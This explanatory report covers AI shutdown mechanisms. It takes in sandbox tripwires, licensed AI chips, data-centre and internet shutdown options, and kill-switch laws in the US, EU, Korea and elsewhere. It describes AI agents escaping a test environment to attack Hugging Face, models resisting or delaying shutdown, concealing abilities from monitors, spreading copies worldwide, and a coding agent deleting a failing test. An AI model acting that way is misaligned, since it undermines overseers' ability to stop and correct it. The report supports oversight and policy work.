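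Conitzer would run the machine inside two sandboxes, one inside the other, with an off switch between them. The outer sandbox would be as strong as possible. The inner one would be deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would also let the machine out of it. For example, developers could set up a public web page that shuts the machine down when it visits. A machine that gained open internet access, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, would go straight to that page. To detect a talent for manipulation, developers could set puzzles about what others are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating someone.

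Unlike the off-switch game, this arrangement doesn't need a competent person to decide when to stop the machine. The machine's own abilities trigger the shutdown. Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers would never create a dangerous machine, provided that four things are true:

- Every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a machine at that intermediate level before they build a stronger one.
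- That machine really does escape and press the switch at once.
- People then stop building stronger machines.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong, and each could fail. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability, or a new model may be so much better than the last that it skips the intermediate level. Training may produce a machine that delays its shutdown to finish other work. A machine might also cause damage to get itself shut down, or first build other machines to make sure it stays off. Conitzer suggests that the goal include shutting down quickly and with few side effects, but that is hard to specify precisely.

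A more ordinary objection is that the machine may waste time looking for the exit. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes a machine that seeks immediate shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful. Conitzer thinks designers can build the machine so that it soon gives up and does its work if it can't escape. He prefers exits that a machine finds either at once or never. An exit that takes years to find poses a different danger because people may depend on the machine by then. Going back to an older model might not help if the machine escaped by using a newly published discovery, since the older model might be able to use it too.

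Even if the machine shuts down as planned, its developers can turn it back on. They might first study how it escaped and conclude that the ability it used was harmless. But a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Each time, the next machine needs greater abilities to reach the switch, and eventually a machine may be able to do serious harm before it is able to reach the switch.

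## Off-switches in chips, data centres and networks

Developers are responsible for training a model to accept shutdown, but if a developer refuses to stop a model or has lost control of it, someone else has to act. A model can't run without chips and electricity, and it can't do much outside its building without a network, so in principle others can stop it by taking these away. The most targeted method is a chip that stops working unless it has a current licence. A government could also shut down a whole data centre. Once a model has spread to many machines in many countries, the remaining options are much cruder, and some would do enormous damage.

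### A chip that needs permission to run

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, proposed AI chips that would need an "operating license", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). CNAS said that versions of the technology already existed, but that engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) offers a detailed design for hardening them.

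Sending a chip an "off" command would be simpler, but an owner can defeat it, like a vehicle lock, by keeping the chip out of reach of signals. Petrie's chip therefore works like the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down. It stops unless it keeps receiving permission:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it, usually through its owner, to the organisation that issues licences.
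2. If the issuer approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is the licence.
3. The chip checks the signature using a public key built into its circuits. A public key can confirm a signature but can't produce one, so taking the chip apart doesn't help anyone forge a licence.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until its owner obtains another licence for a new random number.

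The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. The allowance counts operations, so a "30-day licence" provides enough operations for 30 days of normal use, and an idle chip keeps its remaining allowance.

The allowance also starts at zero each time the chip is switched on. This helps against thieves, who have to unplug a chip to move it. But after a power cut, none of an honest data centre's chips can restart until they contact the issuer, even if they renewed their licences an hour earlier.

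A single checking circuit would be easy to attack, so Petrie would put thousands of them in each chip. Each would control a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data. An attacker normally needs only one weakness, but here they would have to disable most of the checking circuits without damaging the circuits that do the chip's work. Petrie estimates that each checking circuit needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of these circuits would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

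Petrie designed this mainly to stop a secret, well-funded group from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A government that helps make the chips is harder to defend against, because it could plant a flaw at the factory. He suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

### What engineers have built so far

Petrie's chip is only a design. His earlier proposal would use security hardware already in today's chips and could be ready sooner, but a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it by breaking a single point.

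The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, says it has prototyped hardware controls that can contain AI models and end their operation. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, makes the claim in *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) but gives no technical details. In 2023 the institute worked on a related tool with the company Mithril Security. According to Mithril, the tool used a protected area of an Intel processor to guard a model's weights and control how customers used them. It is unclear whether this is the prototype Aguirre meant, and being able to control the use of one model does not mean being able to stop a chip.

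In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California rate chip-level controls as "low" in readiness, meaning they lack even working prototypes. Aguirre's claim came later, but outsiders can't judge it until his institute publishes how the prototype works.

It has proved easier to check where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that engineers have demonstrated on H100s. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested.

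Nvidia already sells its customers a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can verify where their chips are. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool can't disable a chip, but a government that knows where the chips are can at least identify whom to order to switch them off.

### How long a licence should last

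Suppose licences last 30 days and owners renew them when they expire. If the issuer decides to stop a training run just after a renewal, the run can continue for almost 30 days. The average delay would be 15 days. A 24-hour licence would cut the maximum to a day, but chips would also stop sooner if the issuer went offline. With renewals spread evenly over the day, a quarter of the chips would stop within six hours and all of them within 24.

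Owners could protect themselves by renewing early. The table assumes that each renewal restores the licence to its full length.

| Licence length | Renewed every | A refusal stops the chip after | Longest outage that halts no chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | day | 29 to 30 days | 29 days |
| 7 days | day | 6 to 7 days | 6 days |
| 24 hours | hour | 23 to 24 hours | 23 hours |

Early renewal helps with outages, but it doesn't solve the underlying problem that the chip can't distinguish an issuer that is offline from one that has refused to renew. If the chip lets honest users keep working through an outage, it also lets an unwanted run continue for at least as long after a refusal.

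Even a 24-hour licence is too slow for an emergency like the attack on Hugging Face, but an owner who is willing to stop can switch the chips off. Licences are for owners who are unwilling or can't be found, and a delay of a few days may be acceptable when the chips would otherwise keep running. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup if the network fails.

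The issuer sets each chip's allowance separately, so it could also vary how long each one lasts. Chips that serve hospitals might get 30 days, and a new cluster large enough to train a dangerous model might get one day. This would limit the harm from an outage, but the issuer would have to know what each chip was for, and owners would have a reason to lie about it. Petrie thinks later designs might license only particular models or kinds of work. The issuer could then stop one model without stopping everything else on the same chips.

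### Who would hold the keys

Petrie leaves open who would decide whether to grant a licence, but mentions national regulators or a group of countries bound by an agreement. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) had already proposed an off-switch shared by countries including the United States, Britain and China.

A shared switch needs a rule about how many of its holders must agree. Suppose five governments each hold a key, and the chips need a regularly renewed licence with three signatures to keep running. A thief would have to steal three keys to issue licences, and three governments could stop the chips by refusing to sign. If a licence needed only two signatures, a thief with two keys could keep the chips running, and it would take four governments to stop them. If it needed all five, a thief would have to steal every key, but any one government could stop everybody's chips.

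Nvidia opposes kill switches in chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He warned that it would be "a gift to hackers" and would damage trust in American technology. As a precedent, he cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, which encrypted messages but gave the US government a way to read them. Security researchers found serious flaws in it.

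A hacker who stole the issuer's key could approve licences for chips that should have stopped, but could not use the key to stop anyone else's chips. To do that, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or keep the issuer offline for longer than the licences last. Petrie's defences include backup keys in several places and different keys for different batches of chips. These make a disaster less likely, but much of the world's computing would still depend on one institution staying in operation.

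Reber's objection to secret back doors has less force against a licence that buyers know about and engineers can inspect. His parking-brake objection is harder to answer, because the licence exists to override the owner. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing such licences, since customers may prefer chips that nobody else can turn off. But that preference is an obstacle to licensing whatever Nvidia's motives.

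China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia after the United States let the company resume sales of the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely, according to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, a republished news report. Nvidia denied the claim.

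If Washington required licences, Chinese buyers would know, rather than suspect, that a foreign government could stop their chips, which would be a strong reason to buy Chinese ones instead. Giving Beijing one of the keys might reassure them, but if every licence needed its signature, Beijing could also stop chips in the United States.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, would locate chips but not disable them. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The aim is to keep smugglers from diverting the chips to countries such as China.

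Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, co-sponsors the Act. His original plan would also have kept chips from starting up without a proper licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. A draft of the Act reviewed in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* instead prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Foster plans to introduce a separate bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they go online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

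The industry had resisted even the tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Infobae reported that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to maintain that tracking is unworkable.

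A House committee approved the Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed the Act and two related export bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December congressional leaders cleared the Act for the final defence package, Eastland reported. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

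### Shutting down a data centre

A data centre's operator can turn off its servers, network companies can disconnect it, and its electricity supplier can cut the power, all without special chips. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems that are confined to data centres. They rate controls at this level as "high" in readiness, meaning that no technological hurdle remains.

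Disconnecting the network leaves the servers running. The model can no longer reach its users or attack anyone outside, and investigators can examine what it was doing. But a training run can continue if all its data is in the building.

Cutting the power also stops training, though not always at once, because data centres commonly have backup batteries and generators that someone has to turn off as well. The servers lose any unsaved work, but normally not the weights.

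Another option is to slow the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Slow connections make this inefficient, but each chip can still handle smaller jobs. This disrupts other customers less than a power cut would, provided their work doesn't need many chips at once.

The main reason for caution in cutting power to a data centre is the effect on other customers, because it may run hundreds of companies' software alongside the model. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, cites an estimate that 50% to 70% of internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. A power cut there would interrupt services all over the world. If the model is already doing harm, the operator could disconnect its servers first, move other customers' work elsewhere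 and only then cut the power. This staged approach, like the controlled shutdown of a chemical plant, is slower than throwing one switch.

All of this is easy only if the operator cooperates or a government has the legal power to order it. The British government has refused to take a shutdown power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, lists as an open question whether an American president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do it. Even if the president could, data centres in other countries would remain.

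### Copied weights, older chips and foreign data centres

A licence controls a chip but not the files run on it. Even if the issuer stops every chip the developer owns, a thief who has copied a model's weights can still run them on chips that need no licence.

Barnett and colleagues suggest building models that run only on particular hardware, but they rate the readiness of this idea as low too. For now, they would rely on protecting the weights from theft and restricting the release of dangerous open models. Such restrictions could deprive defenders of tools like the open-weight model that Hugging Face used in its investigation.

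A small model is harder to control than a large one. The draft of the Chip Security Act that CSIS reviewed excluded consumer hardware, and Barnett and colleagues hope that any international controls could exclude it too. They warn that such an exemption may be impossible if dangerous models spread widely or need much less computing power than they do now.

Older chips have no licence circuits, and nobody can add Petrie's design to a finished chip. Designing and making new chips takes years, and replacing the old ones takes longer. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip needed a licence from a certain day, the older chips would still provide half of the computing power after 10 months, a quarter after 20 months and about 6% after 40 months, assuming nobody retired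 any.

Although the share falls, the old chips could still run any model they could run on the first day, and more efficient software might let them run better ones. The new rule would do more to limit the largest training runs, which need far more computing power each year, than to stop a copied model.

Controlling chips abroad is a problem of authority more than technology. CNAS concluded that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism. If one major manufacturer stayed out, buyers could avoid licences by using its chips. Location checks also don't catch remote use, because a company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia and use it over the internet without the chip leaving its permitted location. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the American defence package, includes provisions aimed at this kind of use, according to Eastland.

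Barnett and colleagues describe a different approach, in which countries stop making advanced AI chips altogether. Only a few dozen factories can produce them, and rival governments could check from satellite images and electricity use that the factories had closed, without inspecting each other's software. A halt would limit future models but would not stop a dangerous one that existing chips can already run.

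### When a model has spread

The hardest case is a model that copies itself onto machines around the world and causes harm with no one controlling it. No one has had to deal with this, so all the evidence comes from analysis and exercises.

Barnett and colleagues would start by finding the machines that run copies of the model, for example through their internet addresses. If the copies are in a few data centres, the authorities can shut those centres down. If they are on personal computers or in a network of hijacked machines, tracking them down could be "effectively impossible". To slow the spread, cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for the model to rent computers or earn money.

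The authorities would also have to work out who or what was behind the attack. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report, found that identifying the source emerged as a key need. Even a company can be slow to identify its own agents as the source, as happened at OpenAI in July.

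Vermeer, also at RAND, assumes that a model has spread worldwide and is an imminent threat to humanity or to the survival of the US government. He asks what the United States could do alone and quickly, and examines three options.

**Nuclear explosions in space.** A nuclear warhead detonated at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and electronics below. At its peak, the pulse would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre conductor, which could destroy small components. But a metal building without windows reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection. Nobody can find out how well this method works without trying it.

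The strongest part of the electromagnetic pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with time between them for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses could wreck power grids and disable the computers and communications people would need to fight the model. Copies of the model in shielded machines or backups might survive. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might launch their own weapons. Vermeer therefore doubts this is viable.

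One way to shut down the internet is to attack the domain name system, the directory that converts a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States. Because other computers keep copies of the directory, most lookups would fail only after about a day. People would then struggle to reach anything, but a capable model could still use the numerical addresses directly.

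The large networks that carry traffic between countries could stop sending other networks the routes needed to reach them. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but most of these networks are probably outside the United States, and their owners would have to act together. There are too many exchange points (more than 1,000) and undersea cables (over 600 in service or planned) to physically disconnect them all. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but a model trying to stay connected could look for other routes.

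Any form of internet shutdown would interrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run factories and utilities. It would contain an AI model but leave every copy on its machine, and people would have to coordinate the removal of those copies without the internet.

**Using other AI systems.** One program could spread between machines and use up the computing power that the rogue model needs. Another could find and delete copies of the model. Both ideas are speculative, but Vermeer thinks they are relatively more likely to work than the other two options, and they would probably do less damage to human infrastructure. Both programs would have to break into other people's computers, and the first would also slow those computers down. A tightly controlled program may lose to a rogue model that has no such limits, but loosening control may create a second rogue system.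 The defenders' advantage is that they could run their program on whole data centres, while the rogue model would have to steal its computing power.

Vermeer expects that, if the authorities know which machines are involved, a local measure such as cutting power to a group of data centres would work better and do less harm than a nuclear pulse. He also argues that governments that plan together before a crisis could respond locally and nationally at the same time, so no country would have to attempt a global shutdown alone.

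## The AI Kill Switch Act and other laws on stopping AI

Vermeer's options are meant for a model that nobody controls. While a company still runs the model, a government can order the company to stop it if a law gives the government that power. Congress has never passed such a law for AI, so the Commerce Department relied on export controls when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would grant that power.

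The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their own models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The company would carry out the order itself, and the department would have no direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. If it lapses then, he could reintroduce it with better prospects, because his party takes control of the House in January and has elected him to its fourth-highest post there.

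### Which companies and models the bill covers

The bill sets one threshold for the technology and another for the company. An AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If one AI chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million pays for 50 million hours, or 10,000 chips running for almost seven months.

A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such technology, or a product that incorporates it, and offers the technology to others over a network. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. About 2.1 million people paying $20 a month would bring in that much in a year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

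Neither threshold measures what a system can do. A start-up's first model might be dangerous, but the company would have earned nothing from it the year before. The bill also does not make clear whether a model that took $150 million worth of computing to develop would still be covered if cloud computing prices halved and the same work cost only $75 million.

The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, considering systems' capabilities, national security and the burden on small businesses. The figures in the bill could therefore change before any company has to comply with them.

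The bill works best for hosted models. A developer that lets anyone download a model's weights may earn little from it and so fall outside the revenue test. The Secretary would have to consider how developers release their weights when updating the definitions, but a developer covered by the new definitions still could not shut down copies that other people had downloaded.

### What a company would have to be able to do

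Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference, so that the model produces no more output
- end users' access to the model
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky
- shut the technology down.

The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, lists throttling, or slowing a system down, among the required abilities, but under the bill the Secretary only has to consider requiring it. The same is true of disabling a single capability and of moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A stop would do much less harm if the Secretary included these partial measures in the rule.

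The bill also does not mention tests or drills, or require the annual reviews that brokers must do under the market access rule. An AI company could comply even if it had never tried its switch under heavy use. The department would publish standards for shutting down a model, but they would be voluntary and due three months after the rule.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Any of these would be a covered incident:

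- The technology sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights without permission.

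Only the second of these requires harm. It makes sense to stop a model that resists shutdown before it causes ten deaths, but unintended goals are common in ordinary software agents. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished is arguably pursuing one. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary intervene over behaviour that developers often see and usually fix themselves.

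In another respect the power is narrow, because it applies only after an incident has happened. If investigators found that a model was about to attack a power grid, the Secretary might have to show that it had already concealed something or pursued an unintended goal. This would probably not be hard, since those two triggers are broad, but without them the department would have to wait until the attack had caused damage.

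### The order, the appeal and the fines

The Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that protects civilian networks. The order would not need a judge's approval first, whereas American workplace law requires a court order to close a dangerous plant.

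The measures would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. As soon as practicable, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users where it could, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. The department would then check that it had, for example through an audit or inspection, and the Secretary would report to Congress. The check matters because a company may wrongly believe it has finished, as OpenAI did in July when it overlooked a version of its research model.

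A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The bill provides no appeal for customers who depend on the model.

It also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for switching the model back on, as Perez notes. Anthropic got Fable 5 back after 18 days by negotiating with the Commerce Department, and a company under an emergency order might have to do much the same.

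Violating the emergency provisions could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, in each case after a hearing. A company that barely met the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the higher fine would soon ruin it. One that earned $100 million a day would lose a fifth of that revenue and might prefer to pay. The Attorney General could then sue to make it comply.

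There is also a loophole for violations caused by a technical defect, which do not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault in a monthly report. But if a company received an emergency order and its kill switch failed because of a bug, it could argue that it had 30 days to fix the switch.

### Would the bill have covered the attack on Hugging Face?

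Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, opened his case for the bill with the July intrusion, though it is uncertain whether the bill would have applied to that attack. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack and eight days before OpenAI announced its involvement, so the drafters could not have had the incident in mind. This weakens the criticism, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one event.

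OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the attack. The company could argue that the bill covers a model only if customers can use it and it has earned the required revenue. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill this way, describing covered systems as those offered to third parties. On this reading, the bill would not cover the research model, however dangerous it is.

But the availability and revenue tests are in the definition of a covered company, while the definition of covered technology depends only on computing cost. The government could argue that a company qualifies through the products it already sells, and that its duties then extend to every system whose computing cost was high enough, released or not. This seems the better reading, because if the revenue test applied to each model separately, a model released in June 2026 could not be covered until 2027, since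 it earned nothing in 2025. By then a newer model might have replaced it.

The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. ExploitGym was a structured test, and OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did to get a passing score was part of it. The government could reply that the exclusion covers only what happens inside a test, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. Under the bill, red-teaming has to take place in "a controlled environment", and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to take place in a controlled environment, so OpenAI could rely on that phrase instead.

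The exclusion has a good purpose, because developers deliberately provoke models into hiding their abilities or resisting shutdown, and they would have a reason to test less if every success counted as an incident. That purpose doesn't require exempting an attack on an outsider, which favours the government's reading, but a court might still give "other structured testing" its ordinary meaning. Congress could settle this by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment and harms nobody outside it.

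Even if the bill had applied, an emergency order would not have stopped the attack, which was already over when OpenAI discovered on 20 July that the agents were its own. The duty to report incidents might have been more useful. A covered company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI staff had noticed agents breaking the rules on internet access in late May. If that counted as an incident, the government would have received a report by mid-June, almost a month before the attack. A report on the 27 June alert would not have been due until 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. Both the rule-breaking and the alert happened during internal work, so whether OpenAI had to report either would depend on the same argument about testing.

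### Stop buttons and stop orders in other countries

Other governments have already passed laws that mention stopping AI, but these generally provide for either a working switch or someone with the authority to order its use, and seldom connect the two. The best-known example is the EU's AI Act. Once the Act's duties on high-risk systems apply, Article 14 requires providers to design those systems so that the person overseeing one can halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. High-risk systems include some used to make decisions about people.

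The overseer works for the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. No public authority can press the button or order the overseer to press it. The Act also does not define a safe state, although deciding what counts as safe is the main difficulty in stopping an agent that has already sent payments or a car on a motorway.

A deployer must also suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may be dangerous. The deployer usually can't inspect the system and depends on the provider's instructions. A company that puts its own name on a system or substantially modifies it can take over the provider's legal duties, even if another company still runs the model. Perez points out that the duty to act may then pass to the company less able to stop the system.

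In Europe, national regulators can have a dangerous AI system withdrawn from the market or recalled, and a recall can include disabling it for existing users. They normally give the operator up to 15 working days to act first. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model such as Claude to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This comes closest to what the American bill proposes, but it works by controlling what is on the market and was not designed for an emergency that unfolds in hours.

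South Korea has the reverse arrangement. Under a 2020 information technology law, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency head could order a company to use a switch it was not required to install. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how the function might work.

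Unlike the American proposal, the Korean power can be used before anyone is hurt, which is an advantage. Its disadvantage is that any of the agency heads may act, so two could give conflicting instructions, or each could assume that someone else was dealing with the problem.

| Law or bill | What would stop | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system in use | The deployer's overseer | When the overseer sees a need |
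| South Korea, 2020 law | A system or service | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam, 2025 law | A system, by suspension or recall | Its developer or provider, or a state agency | After a serious incident |
| China, 2023 rules on generative AI | A service | Regulators | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious |
| California, 2024 bill (vetoed) | Training, the model and versions derived from it | The developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance |
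| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A covered company's technology | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident |

Britain had no binding AI statute in July 2026, and its government has refused to give itself the power to shut AI down. Ministers who wanted a model stopped would have to persuade its developer, much as San Francisco's mayor had to ask Waymo to remove its cars. A statute would help less against a developer in California than against a data centre in Britain. The developer could cut off British users and keep the model running for everyone else, but shutting down the data centre would still be worthwhile if the dangerous model was running there.

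### California's vetoed bill and the laws that replaced it

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement two years before Lieu's bill. Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derived version they controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability in some circumstances.

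In those respects it went further than the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not mention training runs or duties for companies that only supply computers. It also required developers to state in advance when they would shut a model down and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. It did not let a public official order a running model stopped. According to Perez, the AI Kill Switch Act is the first American proposal that would.

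The state laws passed since then mainly require developers to report problems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both cover incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and makes a catastrophe more likely by doing so. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law gives the official who receives the report any power to stop the model.

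Another Californian proposal, the PAUSE Act, concerned a single conversation rather than a whole model. If someone using a companion chatbot credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop the conversation until a human moderator, working for the company or on its behalf, had reviewed what the person wrote. The bill did not become law. Twelve states have passed laws on such chatbots that require referrals to crisis services, but none requires the chatbot to stop.

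Congress may also limit what states can do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on advanced AI, would bar states from adding requirements on incident reporting and outside audits, Broadband Breakfast reported. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that offer stronger protections. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. A far more sweeping bill, announced in September, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

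### Seven binding laws out of forty

Perez examined forty AI laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found binding requirements to stop anything in only seven. Those seven are the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. His count is generous, since it includes the Californian law for requiring a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output, even though the system keeps running for everyone else.

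Only the EU's Act, South Korea's 2020 law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others act on a service or on someone's use of it. None of the forty covers the servers, chips or power supply an agent runs on, and none specifies who may authorise a restart or what evidence they need.

The AI companies' own policies do not fill these gaps. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a framework that commits them to delay or withhold a model under certain conditions, but none of these frameworks contains a procedure for stopping a model that is already running. OpenAI did shut down its research model in July, but at its own discretion.

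Perez did not survey every country, and he left out laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. Some vehicle codes let an official suspend a robotaxi permit. A complete count would include more powers to stop particular machines, but it would probably not change his conclusion about general-purpose agents, which no vehicle code covers.

### Who stopped harmful AI systems

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He had 1,400 incidents coded, dropped 187 in which AI was incidental, and kept 1,213. In 972 of them, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended in these ways:

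- The company withdrew or suspended the system in 76 cases. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages.
- A regulator or another part of government ordered the stop in 58.
- A court ordered it in 41. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.
- A platform or cloud company cut the system off in 34.
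- A technical mechanism inside the system stopped it in 32.

People and institutions therefore carried out seven out of eight stops, and kill switches in the narrow sense accounted for the rest. This fits the cases of Knight Capital and OpenAI, where the main difficulty was deciding to act.

The 80% figure includes harms that were over in seconds, because Perez did not count withdrawing a system as a stop if the harm was already complete. In a fatal crash in 2016, for example, a Tesla's cameras did not distinguish a white lorry from the bright sky, and the car drove under it. Perez coded this as "no stop" because nothing interrupted the harm while it was happening. The database also contains only publicly reported incidents, and reporters are less likely to hear about a system that someone switched off in time. The share of all dangerous AI behaviour that nobody stops could therefore be much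 lower than 80%.

Perez also examined what was missing in the 972 cases where nobody stopped the system. In 340 of them, a means of stopping it was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, he judged that a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. He coded no incident as impossible to stop, which suggests that he defined "possible" broadly.

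Authority was the missing element in 92% of the cases involving economic harm, but in only 20% of those involving physical harm. For agents, which in this study include self-driving cars and robots, authority was missing in 5 cases and technology in 30.

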